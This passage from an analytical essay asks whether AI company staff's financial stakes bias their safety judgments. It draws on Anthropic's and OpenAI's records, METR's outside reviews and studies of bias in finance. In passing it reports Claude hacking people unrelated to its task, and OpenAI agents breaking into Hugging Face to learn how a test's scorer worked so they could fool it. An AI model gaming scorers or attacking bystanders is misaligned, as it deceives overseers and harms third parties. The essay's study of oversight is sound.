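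In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and the company released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. On those terms Kokotajlo would have kept his shares, but he expected to lose them when he made his decision, so the evidence of his sincerity is hardly weaker.

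The agreements also affect what we can infer from other people's silence. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who had signed one could not publicly say that the company made the world more dangerous, or even that they had signed anything. So if few former staff criticized the company in those years, that would be poor evidence that few had doubts.

Alexander says that dozens of others have left AI companies to warn about the danger. The critics can accept this, because they claim only that having a stake tends to distort people's judgment. Dozens is a small share of many thousands of employees, but we don't know how many of those who stayed would have left if they had no stake.

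The dates of resignations could help test whether equity keeps doubters from leaving. If it does, they should tend to resign soon after a vesting date or a chance to sell. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Anthropic's staff will get their next big chance to sell once the company reports its 2026 results, and a wave of resignations over safety soon afterwards would support that explanation.

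Even then, we would need to know when the leavers' doubts began. A leaver who had been telling friends about their doubts for two years was acting against their own belief for money, while one who began to doubt only after selling fits the critics' theory much better. Diaries and old messages would be more reliable evidence of the timing than the leavers' memories.

### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

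The best-known case on the other side is the letter OpenAI's employees signed after its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned, and most of the directors left.

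Many staff had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its valuation early that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. The independent directors held no equity. The letter's signatories said the board had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission of making sure that AI benefits humanity, and they cited this as a reason the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI. So the two groups disagreed about whether the mission required the company to survive, and the group that thought it did was the one with equity.

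The letter illustrates the critics' argument very clearly, but people might have signed it for several other reasons. The board had given staff almost no explanation, and the signatories complained that it had provided no written evidence for its allegations. Many employees admired Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, so threatening to leave was fairly safe. Once most employees had signed, anyone who held out would have been conspicuous. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part in the decision. He already owned equity when he voted, so the equity can't easily explain why he changed sides.

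The number of signatures also suggests that the chance to sell shares does not fully explain why employees signed. OpenAI was roughly doubling in size every year, so perhaps 385 employees had joined in the previous 12 months and had few or no shares they could sell. Even if everyone who declined to sign was a recent hire, more than 300 of these new employees would still have signed. But they did have unvested equity, which would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed.

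The letter shows that the staff would fight for the company's survival, but someone could have signed it to save a house purchase, out of loyalty or from fear of standing out, without holding any particular view about catastrophe. Nearly everyone signed, so there was too little variation to separate these motives. If only half had signed, a researcher could have checked whether those with the most to sell were more likely to sign.

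### Two lists about Anthropic

The fullest exchange of evidence about companies took place in October 2026. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic for its response to the uproar over a leaked draft bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

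He mentioned Anthropic's part in SB 53, the California safety law, and said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes cite them to promote their own products. The company refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control and supports limits on chip exports. His list, which Mowshowitz summarises, also included a clash with the US Department of War, a policy essay, detailed safety reports and the gift of 5% of the company's stock to its Public Benefit Fund.

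The most impressive example is Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Mythos-class models. It had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei thinks the delay probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic led that competitor in this ability for about eight months, and for half of that time it did not sell the model to the general public.

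Calvin had nine items too. Four were about the speed of development: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on computing to accelerate AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two were about safety policies the company had loosened. The other three were a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", a letter to Congress, and the draft bill.

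Anthropic's letter to Congress is a good example of how a company can interpret ambiguous evidence about its own product. Claude had been hacking people who had nothing to do with its task, and Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later corrected this account. We don't know whether its staff had sincerely preferred the comfortable explanation or had merely thought it would sound better.

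Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden parts of state law and required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these provisions put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, and promised to revise the wording on state law.

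Amodei dismissed the four items about speed as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the remark, the letter and the bill better, but those are mostly failures of communication and politics, and admitting them does Anthropic little harm. He conceded nothing that would have required Anthropic to train its models more slowly. Both a biased chief executive and an unbiased one with a sound strategy would probably divide the list this way.

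The same is true of the decisions themselves, as a few examples show.

| Decision | Why an unbiased company might make it | Why a biased company might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding Mythos back for four months | The model could have enabled serious cyberattacks | It could afford the delay and didn't want the blame for an attack |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | They keep powerful AI from a dangerous government | They hold back Chinese competitors |
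| Signing $500 billion in computing deals | Rivals copy safety practices only from a leading company | The company has adopted a theory of safety that requires it to grow |
| Ending the commitment to pause alone | A pause by one company would hand the lead to careless rivals | The promise came to seem unwise as it became expensive |

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each item on his list. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any item was a nefarious scheme and accepts that they cost Anthropic a good deal, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did in several cases.

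Selected examples can't settle the question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic faces 60 decisions a year in which safety and profit conflict, and that an unbiased leadership would favour safety in 40 of them and a biased one in only 20. Under either leadership, Amodei could list nine sacrifices and Calvin could list nine cases where the company failed to make one. To tell which leadership Anthropic has, we would need something like a complete record of these decisions, including those that never became public.

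### The commitment to pause

The change to Anthropic's pause commitments deserves more weight than most items on either list. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outpaced its safeguards. The third version, issued in February 2026, does not commit the company to stopping unilaterally.

The timing fits the critics' argument, because Anthropic made the promise when a pause was a distant possibility and dropped it when its models were far more capable and a pause would have meant giving up far more. But in 2023 the company could reasonably have hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and pausing alone makes less sense if they don't. It had also warned that it might reconsider. The October 2024 version of its policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent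 protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it first had Mythos-class models. It then held those models back, so it probably did not drop the commitment to rush Mythos to market. But a company can delay a release without pausing development, because it can use the unreleased model internally to help build the next one. Calvin complained that the weaker compliance framework Anthropic introduced alongside its policy contains no binding provisions on internal use.

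The old commitment was also a useful test because Anthropic said in advance what would make it stop. Outsiders could see what the company counted as bad news before it had any reason to explain the news away. Without such a rule, the company weighs the evidence when money is already at stake, and outsiders hear its reasons afterwards. Individuals can set themselves similar tests. At least one Anthropic employee has published a list of things that would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy.

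### What would tell a biased company from an unbiased one?

Every sacrifice on Amodei's list left Anthropic at or near the frontier. He says its strategy works far better from there, so none of these decisions required him to question the belief that the company should lead. If Anthropic's own analysis concluded that it should fall behind, and the company then did so, that would be much stronger evidence that its judgment was unbiased, because a biased company would be very unlikely to reach that conclusion. The absence of such a decision proves little, since an unbiased company might never reach that conclusion either.

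Outsiders could also examine how the company revises its rules. People who reason well can't predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they would have done so already. A company that is learning should therefore sometimes find that its rules were too lax. If each change were independent and equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, the chance that six in a row would all loosen them is 1 in 64. Real changes aren't independent, since a single piece of news, such as rivals not adopting similar rules, could justify several at once. But a long run of revisions that all saved the company money would be hard to explain as learning.

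Another test would be whether employees judge the same conduct differently depending on which company they think is responsible. Anthropic staff could read about an AI company that dropped a promise to pause, with half told that it was Anthropic and half that it was OpenAI. The case would have to be fictional so that memories of real events didn't affect their answers. If the staff excused Anthropic much more readily, they might be biased, or they might have good grounds for trusting its motives. Giving the same cases to OpenAI's staff and to academics would help separate these explanations, because good grounds for trusting Anthropic should persuade some people who don't work there.

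## What do insiders know that outsiders do not, and does it outweigh bias?

Much of the evidence about how an AI company behaves is available only to insiders. This is the main reply to the argument that insiders are poor judges of their own work. A doctor who owns part of a clinic may think too highly of its treatments, but she has examined the patient and knows things an outside critic doesn't.

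Insiders use models that the public can't. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. Insiders also read test results before anyone decides how to present them, and they know whether a colleague who argued for delaying a launch succeeded. They know their leaders, too. An outsider has to guess from interviews whether Dario Amodei would give up revenue for safety, whereas a colleague may have watched him do it.

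Amodei appeals to this kind of experience in his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He calls the advantage of running the race to the top from the frontier "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". He also says that Anthropic made its biological safeguards strict because trials of how much its models could help people misuse biology had worrying results, and because it has blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. Someone who didn't know about those trials could easily mistake the safeguards for public relations.

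If insiders know more about the question, then asking them to adopt outsiders' verdict means asking better-informed people to follow worse-informed ones. But the participation judgment involves several questions, and insiders' knowledge bears on some much more than others.

### Who can see what

To judge whether Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe, a person needs a view on at least five things.

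| Part of the judgment | Who is best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the company's models are | Its technical staff | They can test models months before release |
| How careful the company is | Its staff, though they are judging themselves | They see which rules people follow |
| What rivals would do without it | People who know several companies | It depends on plans that rivals keep private |
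| How much it speeds up the race | Rivals' staff and investors | They know how they reacted |
| How it affects regulation | Legislators and the people who lobby them | They see which arguments work |

Insiders know much more than outsiders about what AI models can do. Anthropic's staff had Mythos-class models about four months before the general public did. Some models stay internal for longer, and outsiders can only speculate about them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report about the dangers of its models, Mowshowitz wondered whether an internal system that the company calls Model 2 was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up.

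But not everyone who works at a company knows its secrets. Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees don't run its safety tests, and someone who sells Claude to banks may know less about its dangers than an outside researcher who studies them full time.

Insiders see far more of a company's safety practice than outsiders do, but they can miss important failures. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier that screens for dangerous uses of its models had had a gap for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and that the disclosure worsened its past rating for chemical and biological risks. Even an honest, unbiased employee who vouched for those safeguards during those months would have been wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face while it was happening.

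Insiders' advantage mostly disappears when the question is about rivals. An Anthropic engineer knows OpenAI through its publications, gossip and colleagues who used to work there. Those colleagues chose to leave, so they are probably more critical of OpenAI than the people who stayed, and their knowledge becomes more outdated every month. Somebody like Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, is better placed to compare them. So are evaluators who have seen inside several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

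The effect on the race is even harder to judge, because a company's staff are likely to see a lopsided sample of the evidence. A rival that copies one of Anthropic's safety practices usually says so in public, so Anthropic's staff hear about it. But they don't attend the meeting where a rival decides to cut a month from its own testing in response to a new Claude model. Amodei may therefore have learned his lesson repeatedly, but only from the favourable part of the evidence.

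Knowledge about regulation is divided differently. Anthropic's policy staff know what they intended their draft bill to do, but people who work on state AI laws know better how its wording would have affected those laws, and an engineer who trains models may know neither.

Insiders know most about whether the technology is dangerous and how their company handles it. They know much less about what the world would be like without the company, which they also need to know to judge whether their participation reduces risk.

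### When a biased insider is the better guide

A well-informed person with a bias can still be more accurate than an unbiased person who knows little. Suppose we could score a company's true effect on the risk in points, and people tried to estimate it. Bias is the average amount by which their estimates miss in one direction. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average, for example because people lack information. The two add up in a simple way:

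expected squared error = bias² + variance

Estimates can be scored by adding the square of their bias to the square of their standard deviation, with lower scores being better. An insider with a bias of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 225 + 100 = 325. An outsider with no bias and a standard deviation of 20 scores 400. The insider is the better guide in this example, even though the insider's bias is larger than their typical random error.

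A listener who knew that insiders lean 15 points in their company's favour could do even better by subtracting 15 from their estimates. That would leave only the variance, for a score of 100.

Nobody has measured the bias of AI insiders. Suppose the listener's best guess is 15 points, but with a standard deviation of 20, so a bias of zero or 35 would not be very surprising. Subtracting 15 is still right on average, but it will often remove far too much or too little. The corrected insider's expected squared error is now 400 + 100 = 500, which is higher than the outsider's.

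With these numbers, an insider's uncorrected estimate is more accurate than the outsider's if the insider's bias is less than about 17 points. If the listener corrects for the bias, the insider's estimate is more accurate if the listener's uncertainty about the bias is below the same threshold. That uncertainty matters as much as the bias, and it is considerable, because the gap between opposing sides was almost five times as large among the buyers' and sellers' agents as among the debaters, and neither group worked in AI.

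The example may also overstate the insider's advantage by assuming that their estimate of the company's whole effect is twice as precise as the outsider's. Suppose the insider has a standard deviation of 5 on events inside the company and the outsider has 15, but both have 20 on what would happen without the company. If the errors are independent, the variances add up to 425 for the insider and 625 for the outsider. The insider is three times as precise about the company but only 21% more precise overall. With the same bias of 15, the insider now scores 650, slightly worse than the outsider's 625, because most of the uncertainty is about what would happen without the company, which neither of them can see.

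Listeners can also combine the two advisers' estimates. If the corrected insider scores 500, the outsider scores 400 and their errors are independent, the best weighted average scores about 222, which is much better than either alone. That average gives the insider 44% of the weight, even though the insider is the less accurate of the two.

Averaging the judgments of more insiders reduces their random errors but not a bias they share. A hundred insiders with the same unknown bias would score 401 after correction, no better than a single outsider, while four outsiders with independent errors would score 100. Real outsiders read one another's work, so their errors aren't independent either. Because employees may share a bias, a petition signed by hundreds of them in support of their company should carry little more weight than a few careful statements from them.

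### Bankers who bought at the peak

All these numbers are invented. Better evidence would come from real cases in which experts with a stake in the outcome made a judgment that could later be checked. The American housing crash is one such case. Bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had better information about the mortgage market than almost anybody, and their pay depended on the boom continuing.

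Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether managers who worked in mortgage securities saw the crash coming by examining their own home purchases and sales. A bonus might lead a trader to sell mortgages he knows are bad, but it gives him no reason to buy a second house just before prices collapse. The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006 and traced their property dealings through public records. The comparison groups were 400 analysts who covered other industries, often at similar finance firms, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

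If the managers had known that house prices would fall, they should have sold houses or at least stopped buying them. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with seven for the analysts and eight for the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. After adjusting for age, the managers' modelled housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010.

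Better information can't explain why the managers bought homes at a higher rate than the analysts, since it should have made them more cautious. Ignorance doesn't explain it well either, because managers who knew no more than the analysts should have bought at about the same rate. The managers seem to have been more optimistic than people who knew less. Those who sold mortgage securities also did worse trading their own homes than those who invested in the securities, which fits the idea that having to sell a product improves a person's opinion of it.

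This doesn't prove that the managers' stake caused their optimism. Selection could also explain it, and the difference between managers and lawyers in 2005 could have been due to chance. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether some managers had bet against housing in other ways, and they acknowledge that a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

The managers knew a great deal, but mostly about how to price a particular bundle of loans. That expertise may have given them confidence, but not much insight, about whether house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An AI engineer's knowledge of a model may likewise be of little help in judging what the world would be like without her employer.

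In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers. The lawyers knew the market but didn't make mortgage securities. They still had a financial interest, since a busy housing market brings them work, but their results suggest that the best judges may be people close to an industry who don't make its main product.

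### Central banks and quantitative easing

Central bank economists are a closer parallel to a company's safety researchers, because they study whether their own bank's policies work. After 2008, many central banks tried quantitative easing (QE), buying large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of its effects on output and prices, some by central bank staff and some by academics.

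On average, the studies estimated that purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised output by 0.24% at the peak. After the researchers adjusted for country and the authors' experience, papers written entirely by central bankers put the effect about 0.15 percentage points higher than papers written entirely by academics. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half the academic ones. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

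The gap doesn't show who was right. Central bankers might understand QE better, and academics could have underestimated it. But Fabo and colleagues also found signs of pressure. Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output later had better careers, and an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly half a step up in rank. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said managers always review research before publication, and another 21% said managers often do.

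The most telling comparison is with Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed QE. Its economists presumably had much the same expertise as other central bankers, but papers they worked on found smaller effects on output than academic papers did. If expertise explained why other central bankers found larger effects than academics, the Bundesbank's economists should have found larger effects too. The evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that their employer's opinion influenced their findings more than their expertise did.

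Some results fit a different explanation, that people who believe in government intervention choose to work at central banks. If central bankers were mainly defending their employer, they should have been more favourable to their own bank's programme than to another's. Fabo and colleagues found no sign of this, but few papers covered more than one country, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

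The size of the gap is disputed. *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme results. The difference in estimated effects on output shrank from 0.15 percentage points to 0.04 with one method and to almost nothing with another, and neither of the smaller figures was statistically distinguishable from zero. The findings about careers and positive language held up. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) re-examined the question in a reply subtitled "Robust Evidence".

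Weale and Wieladek also have a stake, since they had worked at the Bank of England and wrote one of the original 54 studies. Their statistical point is sound, because a few extreme estimates can distort an average. But the extreme estimates came mostly from papers with many central bank authors. If bias produces an occasional wildly favourable study, a method that plays down extreme results will hide some of that bias.

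Better information doesn't explain the bankers' purchases or, as far as we can tell, the central bankers' estimates. A mixture of bias and selection is more likely in both cases. But neither case shows that insiders' judgment is useless. The typical central bank paper and the typical academic paper both found that QE raised output, but their estimates of how much differed. If AI insiders were biased to the same degree, their bias would matter most when the arguments for and against their company were almost evenly balanced.

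### Have AI insiders forecast progress better?

The best evidence that AI insiders know something useful is Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts, in which company leaders predicted AI progress more accurately than academics, superforecasters or the public. But their accuracy may not come from secret information. Daniel Kokotajlo published one of the better-known early forecasts of the present AI boom in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Perhaps people who take rapid progress seriously forecast it well and are also more likely to join AI companies.

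We know less about ordinary staff. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their forecasts with those of similarly knowledgeable outsiders. The closest evidence is about how well staff judge what AI can already do, and it isn't encouraging.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but these programmers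 misjudged the tools' effect despite having used them.

A more recent disagreement between Anthropic and METR was more about wording than facts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

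Here insiders and outsiders had much the same data and reached nearly the same number. Anthropic then described that number in the more reassuring way. This didn't require dishonesty, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader who saw only the public version would have got the wrong impression.

### Giving outsiders access

Insiders can share some of what they know. Anthropic tried this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company released the report with a review by other members of its staff and one by METR. Under its current policy, it issues such reports every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking outside reviews of them (quoted by Mowshowitz in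 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

Outside reviewers matter because a company chooses what to put in its own report. For its review, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy of the company's report, an internal review drafted by Anthropic's staff and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR published four more reviews in 2026, for which its access varied.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
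|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May, on automated research | The report and other private materials | Risk very low; Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October, on misaligned models | Only the company's internal report | Risk low; doubts about the methods |
| November, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low; an early-warning threshold may have been crossed |

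Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, which counts in favour of insiders' judgment, but found fault with how Anthropic had reached it. An insider who reaches the right answer by weak arguments may have good instincts that are hard to put into words. The risk may also have been so low that almost any method would have given the right answer.

METR (2026) wrote in its March review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In its May review, it said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the company's original evidence alone. Part of the reassurance thus came from public use, which anyone could observe. There will be no such evidence for a model the company keeps to itself, so insiders' testimony matters most when outsiders have the least evidence to check it against.

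METR's access has since grown. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

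The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a visit can achieve and what its limits are. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

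The visitors changed the public understanding of what had happened. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's original account as agents breaking in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That is more worrying than stealing solutions, because agents that learn to fool one scorer might fool others.

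But the visiting researchers nearly worked from incomplete data. OpenAI had planned for them to visit for two days. It invited them back after they questioned how it had put together the records, and again after they pointed out that the records were incomplete. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Any employee who had worked on the incident from the start might have told them that on the first morning. Outsiders with six days can check an insider's claims, but they are still learning what the terms in the records mean.

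OpenAI also decided what METR could investigate. The scope included the attack but excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. So METR could explain how the agents behaved, but it had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI had responded, which is the part of safety practice that insiders have most reason to judge generously.

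### What stays confidential

Even evaluators who have seen the evidence may not be able to share it. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say which kinds of important evidence were missing. Readers of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) can therefore learn that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold, but they can't check much of the reasoning. They have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

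Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other AI developers. A company that worries about an AI race shouldn't publish methods that would accelerate it, and METR (2025) had found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report justified on balance. But the details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research are also among the best evidence of how much Anthropic adds to the race. The more a company's methods could speed up its rivals, the stronger its case for keeping them secret, and the less outsiders can tell about its effect on the pace of AI.

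Secrecy also restricts individual employees. Before Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he agreed to get the company's approval for anything he published specifically about his work there, though he kept the right to write freely on other subjects. This is generous by most employers' standards, but it means the company can block publication of his most valuable evidence, which is what he sees at work. The general opinions he can publish freely are ones he could have formed anywhere.

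More disclosure wouldn't remove every disagreement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. People with full access can still weigh ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them, so bias can affect how insiders interpret the same information that makes them worth listening to.

METR's reviews also address a narrower question than whether taking part in AI development reduces risk. They assess whether particular models are dangerous, or how fast AI is accelerating research. A company could pass every such review and still make the world more dangerous by forcing its rivals to hurry. Amodei can't find out from inside Anthropic whether its releases have ever made rivals shorten their safety testing. METR has worked with several of those rivals, so it could ask their staff in confidence.

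## Are there outsiders without stakes of their own?

Most people who know Anthropic well compete with it, depend on it, hope for its employees' donations or have built a career on opposing it. METR, for example, would be a better judge of the company if it didn't need Anthropic's cooperation to keep its staff inside. This weakens the critics' fifth premise, that people with less at stake can judge whether Anthropic lowers the risk.

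| Outsider | Reason to think well of Anthropic | Reason to think badly of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies and their investors | Its success raises the value of the whole industry | They win customers and recruits if it loses its reputation for safety |
| Safety charities and their funders | Its founders and staff may give them money | Other donors may prefer a critic |
| Evaluators | They need access | Alarming findings make their work seem necessary |
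| Academics | Grants, computing credits, future jobs | Published criticisms they would have to take back |
| Campaigners | Little | Their income and following depend on having something to oppose |
| Former employees who kept shares | The value of the shares | They would like to have been right to leave |
| Governments | A national lead in AI | Voters who distrust the industry |
| General public | Useful products | Fear for their jobs and safety |

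Evaluators may lose access if they are too harsh, but they will struggle to justify their role if they never find a problem. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said that the institute and Anthropic still worked closely together, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing the institute. Still, even a state's own evaluator can go without access. By contrast, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complains that METR and others use talk of safety to make themselves overseers of the industry. A law that put evaluators inside every AI company would give METR more influence.

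Governments have national interests to protect. The Trump administration has been keen to beat China in AI, as Fortune (2026) notes, so it would not welcome a finding that America's leading companies should stop.

The general public comes closest to having no stake in Anthropic itself. Most people would lose little money if the company failed, and they could die if it is wrong about the risk. But few know whether Anthropic's releases make OpenAI hurry, and they have little reason to find out, since one person's opinion changes nothing.

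### The MisAnthropic statement

The largest public verdict on Anthropic by outsiders, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

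*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed the statement by the following evening, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charge that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new version of its safety policy, but the company did drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

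The statement's website names 92 signatories. Several have businesses that could benefit if Anthropic lost customers or influence:

- Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct rival, and now runs another AI company.
- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, where developers share open models that compete with Claude.
- Joseph Jacks invests in open-source software companies, which strict rules on AI models could hurt.
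- Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz run companies that make computer hardware for AI.

Roughly a fifth of the 92 signatories lead or founded groups that work or campaign on AI's dangers. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. They have public positions to defend. The head of the Authors Guild and several writers also signed, and writers as a profession are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their books.

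About half of the 92 are academics. Many of them, such as the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, have no obvious business interest in Anthropic's failure. They probably have the fewest conflicts of interest of anyone on the list, but training in mathematics doesn't especially prepare someone to judge how AI companies react to one another.

The wording helped make such a broad coalition possible. Signatories had to agree that Anthropic warns of losing control of AI, but not that the warning is right. Steven Pinker, who signed, had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, while Elmore wants development to pause. People who think Anthropic's warnings are hype and people who think they are understated can both object to the company issuing them while it continues to develop AI.

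The signatories also didn't have to compare the world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than whatever would replace it, which is roughly what Carlsmith believes. The statement is therefore better evidence that many people distrust Anthropic than that the company's existence raises the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's public remarks around the time of the listing did not address these charges one by one. A spokesperson, responding to critics in general, told Nolan that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". At the opening of trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, who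 runs CAIS, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". An obsession with safety would not protect Anthropic from the fault he alleged, since people who care intensely about safety have more need of such a belief than people who don't.

Hendrycks has also claimed that some safety groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or their funding. He named no groups, so nobody can check with them. As the organiser, he has a motive to believe his support is wider than it looks, and a group's director who disagrees with him may find it easier to cite funding worries than to tell him so. The claim is still plausible, because a lot of money is at stake.

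### Charities that hope for Anthropic's money

The largest established funder in the field already has a tie to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

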